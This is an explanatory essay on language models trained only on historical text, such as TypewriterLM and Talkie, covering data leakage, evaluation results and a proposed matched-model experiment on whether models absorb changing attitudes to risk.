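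Naming a year in the prompt cannot replace training models on text from different periods, because an ordinary model has already learned from later text. Göttlich and colleagues compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed.

### A model that stops in 1913

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) trained on English text dated 1700 to 1913. The text contains 54 billion tokens, a tiny amount by modern standards, and the model was trained on it about two and a half times over. Nearly 98% of it comes from books in Harvard's libraries. The rest includes British Library books, parliamentary debates, scientific papers and trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court.

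A scan of a book from 1850 may include a modern library stamp, catalogue number or web address, so selecting old books isn't enough to keep modern text out of the training data. Luo and colleagues removed as many of these additions as they could. They also built the model's vocabulary from the old text alone, so that it contains no modern words.

Modern influence is harder to keep out of post-training, because the sample answers usually come from living people or modern models. Luo and colleagues therefore accepted an answer only if its words came from a pre-1913 passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". This keeps out modern vocabulary, but modern attitudes may still get in, because a present-day model ranked the candidate answers in the main set of 1,000 examples and could have ranked the more cautious ones higher.

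Luo and colleagues tested for leaks of later text using a list of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events from around 1913 onward, while Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary modern model, showed no such change. The researchers then asked several historical models about 1,744 of the events. One post-trained version of TypewriterLM gave correct information about 0.6% of the events after 1913, and for 0.1% it also gave the right year. But for events before 1913, these figures were only 20.3% and 6.2%. The low leak rates are therefore only modestly reassuring, because a model that recalls so little of the text it was meant to learn would also recall little of any text that leaked in.

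Luo and colleagues traced leaked information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to journals and other series that began before 1913. The catalogue gave the year each series started, so later volumes passed the date filter. They warn that later social values could have leaked in too and would be much harder to detect. Later attitudes to risk would also be hard to detect, because a cautious sentence contains no date or name that shows when it was written. However, such leaks should make a model trained on old text more like a modern one, so they are more likely to hide a difference between periods than to create one.

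### Talkie and its modern twin

Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court decisions as well as books. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) chose this cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. They filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the final model also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

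Levine and colleagues post-trained Talkie on questions and answers taken from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate Talkie's replies, and trained Talkie to produce replies that scored well. They acknowledge that this brings in modern habits. For example, the smaller version at one point began to answer in numbered lists, like a web article. If Claude also scored careful advice higher, Talkie's chat version could be as cautious as a 2026 assistant while using the vocabulary of 1930. Researchers studying risk should therefore test the base model.

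Talkie's most useful feature for this purpose is that it can be compared with a second base model, trained on modern web pages. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the models' download page, describes the two as having the same architecture and the same amount of training computation. The modern model does better on standard tests, although removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The two are similar at understanding language and handling numbers, so both may be able to understand a simple lottery.

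### Can a modern model pass for an old one?

Adapting a modern model would cost less than training one from scratch. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood and colleagues compared three methods, using books from 1905 to 1914. They gave GPT-4o passages to continue in the same style, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on about 2,000 passages from the period, and used GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Another program then estimated the date each continuation appeared to come from.

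They compared these estimates with those for genuine passages, using a measure that is zero when the two sets of dates have the same distribution. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help. The fine-tuned model scored 0.002 and GPT-1914 scored 0.006.

Fine-tuning was less convincing to human readers. Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again on about 200 questions and answers from the period, then showed experts four answers to each question and asked which was genuine. The experts chose the real answer 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 30% of the time. Random guessing would have selected each 25% of the time. The model's answers resembled writing from 1910, but experts could still distinguish them from genuine ones. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that simulating historical perspectives reliably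 may require training a model on period text from the start.

Newer models imitate the past much better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897 or a history by an Indian nationalist. The two scoring methods gave opposite rankings of the models.

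In the first, they measured whether a model gave the genuine answer a higher probability than answers that were wrong or didn't fit the period. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each of the two base models did so.

| Type of question | Talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap in a text | 39.5 | 18.2 |
| Writing for a given context | 24.9 | 13.6 |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0 | 34.1 |

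The two models share an architecture and a training budget, so the difference between them comes from their training text. A test of absorption needs the same comparison, which here covers historical writing in general. The result does not yet show a difference in attitudes, because many of the answers are long enough that old-fashioned style alone could lead Talkie to assign them a higher probability.

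In the second test, models wrote their own answers, and modern commercial models did far better. For writing in a given context, on a scale where genuine answers average 90, GPT-6-Astra scored 71.4 and Talkie's chat version scored 32.9. For knowledge, they scored 96.1 and 22.6. A modern model may therefore be the better choice for a museum exhibit or a history lesson. It cannot replace a model trained only on older text in a test of absorption, because it learned to imitate 1884 from training text that also covers later years.

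The modern models also tended to caricature the period. They wrote dialogue with "thee" and "thou" where people of the time would not have used them, and sometimes made women exaggeratedly pious. A simulated Victorian woman who refuses a gamble may be another such caricature.

Underwood and colleagues suggest taking advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how the probability a model assigns to it changes with the period, country and type of writing named in the prompt. Researchers could do the same with old advice about speculation or dangerous work. But Underwood and colleagues thought none of the models they tested scored well enough to be a firm basis for such an experiment.

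### What a conversation with 1930 can show

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, used Talkie to study people living today. They recruited 240 people in Britain and the United States and asked them how much people valued kindness and honesty a century ago and how much they do now. Half of the participants then talked to Talkie and half to GPT-5.5. In between, they tried to predict how the model would complete sentences about moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband could support her.

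Before the conversation, both groups thought people had become less moral. Afterwards, that belief had disappeared in the Talkie group and barely changed in the other. On a seven-point scale, the average difference (present minus past) went from −0.80 to 0.07 in the Talkie group and from −0.61 to −0.54 in the other group.

Talkie affected people differently from GPT-5.5, but the cutoff date may not be the reason. Yakura and colleagues point out that the models also differ in size, style and ability, and that participants knew which kind they were talking to. They recommend repeating the comparison with Talkie's twin. They also suggest a series of models with cutoffs spread over a century, to help separate the effect of the date from that of other differences.

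The experiment cannot show whether people in 1930 held the views that Talkie expresses. Yakura and colleagues say that would require evidence from the period itself. Some of their questions came from Gallup polls, but the earliest of these is from 1936, so even the best available check comes several years after Talkie's training text ends.

Their format would suit questions about risk. An investigator could give a base model an unfinished sentence such as "Putting half of one's savings into a friend's business is" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "sensible" and "foolish".

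### The closest test on a question about risk

No published study appears to have measured willingness to take risks in models trained only on text from a particular period. In the closest study, *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) started with BERT, a small language model trained only on Wikipedia and books. They trained separate copies further, each on a week of coronavirus articles from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio, and compared each copy's answers with those of Americans who named that outlet as their main source of news.

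BERT's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the survey results before the further training and 0.46 after it. In copies trained on successive weeks of the New York Times, the predicted share of the newspaper's readers who called the virus a "minor threat" to the population's health fell from about 45% in late January 2020 to about 25% over the next few months, in line with the surveys.

This is good evidence that text from a particular week can make a model's answers more like those of the people who read it. But the question is about how dangerous the virus is, and someone can learn that a danger has grown without becoming less willing to take risks. The news reported rising case numbers, so the model could have learned facts rather than a norm. Chu and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They also used survey results to convert the model's scores into percentages,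 so the figures of 45% and 25% do not come from the text alone.

The method worked less well on economic confidence. Across 22 monthly survey questions, the correlation was only 0.10. It was 0.38 for questions about how the country's economy had been doing, but negative for questions about how people's own circumstances had changed. This is discouraging for research on risk attitudes, because questions about willingness to take risks are also about the respondent.

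### A matched pair of models

The full test needs two models with the same architecture, number of parameters and amount of training, one trained on older text and the other on newer text. It also needs one set of questions about risks that surveys show people became more cautious about between the two periods, and another about risks on which surveys show their attitudes did not change. The investigator should choose both sets before seeing the models' answers.

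Base models are the better choice here because they have no post-training that could differ. The investigator can offer a bold and a cautious answer, read off the model's probability for each, and calculate

willingness = P(bold) / [P(bold) + P(cautious)]

Buchanan and Foster also add up the probabilities a model gives to the available answers, which is especially important for a base model. If the two answers together have a probability of only 2%, the model would almost always have written something else, so the ratio between them means little.

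In this invented example, the figures are averages over each set of questions.

| | Older text | Newer text | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks where people became more cautious | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Risks where people did not change | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

The model trained on newer text is more cautious about everything. Willingness fell by 0.14 on the first set of questions, which covers risks where people's attitudes changed, and by 0.04 on the second set, where attitudes stayed the same. The smaller fall may be because newer text contains more warnings of every kind. Subtracting it leaves 0.14 − 0.04 = 0.10, the part of the fall specific to the risks where attitudes changed. Without the second set, an investigator would attribute the whole 0.14 to the changed norm.

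If people's own willingness fell by 0.20 on the first set and stayed the same on the second, the models reproduced half of the change. A memorised trend towards caution, or a general difference between the two training runs, would lower the models' willingness by about the same amount on both sets, so the specific fall would be near zero.

The subtraction assumes that risk-taking would have fallen equally in both sets if people's attitudes had not changed, which is not always plausible. Suppose the first set is all about shares and the second is all about sport. Modern web pages about investing are full of legal warnings that prices can go down, and these could make the newer model's answers about shares more cautious even if investors had not changed. Covering a mixture of subjects in each set would reduce this problem. The investigator should also add a third set, about risks that people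 became more willing to take. If the newer model's answers are bolder on that set and more cautious on the first, a general drift towards caution cannot explain both changes.

The margin of error also depends on the number of questions. Suppose the fall varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 40 questions in each set, the margin of error on the specific fall of 0.10 is about 0.07. With 10 in each set, it is about 0.13, so the result could easily be due to chance.

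Two models can also differ by chance, since training involves random choices. The investigator should therefore train several copies of each, and also compare two models trained on separate random halves of the newer text. The specific fall between those two should be close to zero. Training this many models is only affordable if they are small. GPT-1914, which has 774 million parameters, cost about $1,440 to train, but its writing is not very coherent.

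### Choosing the two periods

Talkie and its twin are the obvious pair to start with because they already exist. Identical answers to every question about risk would be some evidence that the period of the text matters little. If the answers differed, an investigator could not tell whether the difference matched a change in people, because there are no surveys of willingness to take risks from 1930. Nearly everything else about the text also changed between 1930 and the modern web.

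The Ranke-4B models, which Göttlich and colleagues are developing at the University of Zurich, have cutoff dates that are closer together. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the models have 4 billion parameters and their training text ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The 1929 and 1933 cutoffs fall on either side of the worst years of the Great Depression, which Malmendier and Nagel linked to decades of lower share ownership. Surveys from the time are missing here too, though records of what people did with their money could partly replace them.

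Models with more recent training cutoffs could be compared with better human data. Luo and colleagues mention several families of models, built for research in finance, with a separate cutoff for each year between 2000 and 2024. The largest have 4 billion parameters. Models with cutoffs in 2007 and 2010 could be compared with surveys in Italy and the United States that asked the same people about financial risk before and after the financial crisis. A question about adventure could serve as one of the stable items, since Mentus found no significant trend in the group of values that includes adventure in Western Europe.

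However, consecutive models may learn from almost the same text. If a model's text covers a century evenly, four more years add only 4% to it. Even a sharp change in attitudes might then affect the model too little to detect, so finding no difference between models would be weak evidence that they don't absorb such changes.

### Further training on a known change

A second version of the test gives the new text more weight. The investigator takes one base model whose training text ends before a known change and makes two copies. The investigator then trains one copy further on text from during and after the change, and the other on the same amount of text from just before it. Both copies answer the same two sets of questions.

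To study the financial crisis, researchers would start with a model trained on text up to 2004. They would train one copy further on newspapers from 2005 and 2006, and another on 2008 and 2009 issues of the same newspapers. If models learn the norm from text, the second copy should become more cautious about investments than the first, but the two should differ little on risks unrelated to money.

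Fine-tuning on text from a particular period changes what models write about social groups. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) gave three models further training on bestselling novels, with a separate copy for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They asked each copy to complete sentences, such as one about the chief executive of a company, and counted who appeared in the answers. The share of women in leadership roles rose from 8% for the 1950s to 22% for the 2010s. Negative portrayals of Islam rose from 26% to 38% in the 2000s, possibly because of the attacks of September 2001.

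Training on 593 novels was enough to shift these answers in models that had already learned from text of every period, so a similar experiment on risk seems feasible. But Madhusudan and colleagues measured how characters are portrayed and did not compare the results with surveys. The share of women who run companies may have changed by a different amount in novels than in real life.

Yakura and colleagues propose a stricter comparison: extend a 1930 model to 1950 twice, once with text about the Second World War and once without. They note that nearly all text from those years mentions the war, so researchers would have to construct the second collection. The financial crisis poses the same difficulty, so the comparison above uses real text from 2005 and 2006 instead of invented text from a 2009 without a crisis.

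Training an extra copy of the model only on reports of prices, bankruptcies and job losses from 2008 and 2009, without any advice or opinion, could help to separate the effects of facts and norms. If this copy became as cautious as the one trained on complete newspapers, the model probably inferred caution from the bad news. If only the copy trained on complete newspapers became more cautious, that would be better evidence that it learned a norm.

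A null result would also need checking, because the questions might be unable to detect any change. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have a chosen risk attitude, and its choices matched the target closely. An investigator could train another copy the same way to confirm that the questions detect a change when there is one.

Text that a model learns last may affect its answers more than it would if it were spread throughout training. A clear positive result could therefore show that text can change a model's risk-taking without showing that text caused GPT-4o's level of caution.

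### Whose text survives

Surviving text over-represents educated and well-connected people. TypewriterLM is an extreme case, since almost all of its text comes from one university's collections. Göttlich and colleagues report the researcher Ahmad's warning that the choice of archives and languages to digitise also shapes these models.

One reply is that a bias present in both periods largely cancels out when the two models are compared. If educated men wrote most of the text in both periods, the difference between the models shows how educated men's writing changed, and researchers can compare that change with surveys of educated men. This tests a narrower version of the claim that models absorb society's changing attitudes to risk.

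The reply fails if different kinds of people were writing in each period. In the collection that Madhusudan and colleagues used, male novelists outnumber female ones, but by less in recent decades. If women write more cautiously about risk than men, their growing share would make the text more cautious even if neither men's nor women's attitudes had changed. This problem is worse in the comparison between Talkie and its twin, because far more kinds of people write web pages than ever published books. Researchers can reduce it by using the same kinds of source in both periods, such as the same newspapers, and by matching writers' sex and occupation where they know them.

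### Small collections and bad scans

Old text is scarce and often badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. They also found that better transcription software sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text.

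Comparing models trained on text from different periods could easily produce a false result. A model that cannot interpret a question tends to give each of two answers a probability of about 0.50. If the model trained on older text gives the risky answer 0.50 for this reason, and the newer one gives it 0.40 because it interprets the question correctly and favours caution, the difference looks like a fall in willingness to take risks.

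Researchers can check whether a model is confused by asking questions with an obviously better answer, such as a choice between a guaranteed $10 and a guaranteed $5. They should exclude any model that often gets these wrong. They can also degrade the newer text to match the older text, by cutting it to the same length and adding the same kinds of scanning error. Talkie's twin was trained on text that was digital from the start, so the training texts for this pair are not yet matched in this way.

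### Old words and old stereotypes

Li and colleagues showed that the associations of the word "risk" have changed, so two models trained on text from different periods could respond differently to the word while having the same attitude to a gamble. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the word out and describing a situation that readers in both periods would recognise, such as lending money to a neighbour or crossing a frozen river.

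Whether a question is worded in old or modern prose can also affect a model's score. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a test in which models choose the sensible ending to a description of an everyday activity. When the wording was changed to older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of GPT-2 XL, an early model trained on modern text, fell from 48% to 41%. Investigators should therefore ask every question in both old and modern wording, and trust a difference between the models only if it appears in both.

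The most serious objection is that a model trained on a period's text learns that period's stereotypes along with its norms. Stories may be an especially distorted source. *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (2026) compared simulated characters from American films with real Americans who answered the World Values Survey between 1990 and 2019, on questions such as whether men make better political leaders. The gap between men and women was wider among the characters. A model that learned from fiction could therefore exaggerate real differences between men and women.

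If models trained on text from different periods give different answers, a stereotype that stayed the same cannot explain the difference, but one that changed could. For example, if writers portrayed investors as more timid in 2010 than in 2005, the newer model would be more cautious whether or not real investors were.

The best available way to tell whether models reflect changing attitudes or repeat stereotypes is to look for risks where portrayals and behaviour diverged. For example, surveys might show older women becoming bolder with money, while novels and newspapers continued to portray them as timid. Text from the period would contain both the stereotype and some traces of the real change, perhaps in letters, financial columns or reports of what women bought. If a model trained on this text simulated bolder older women than a model trained on earlier text, it would have learned more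 than the stereotype. If its simulated women were just as timid, it would have reproduced the portrayal and missed the real change.
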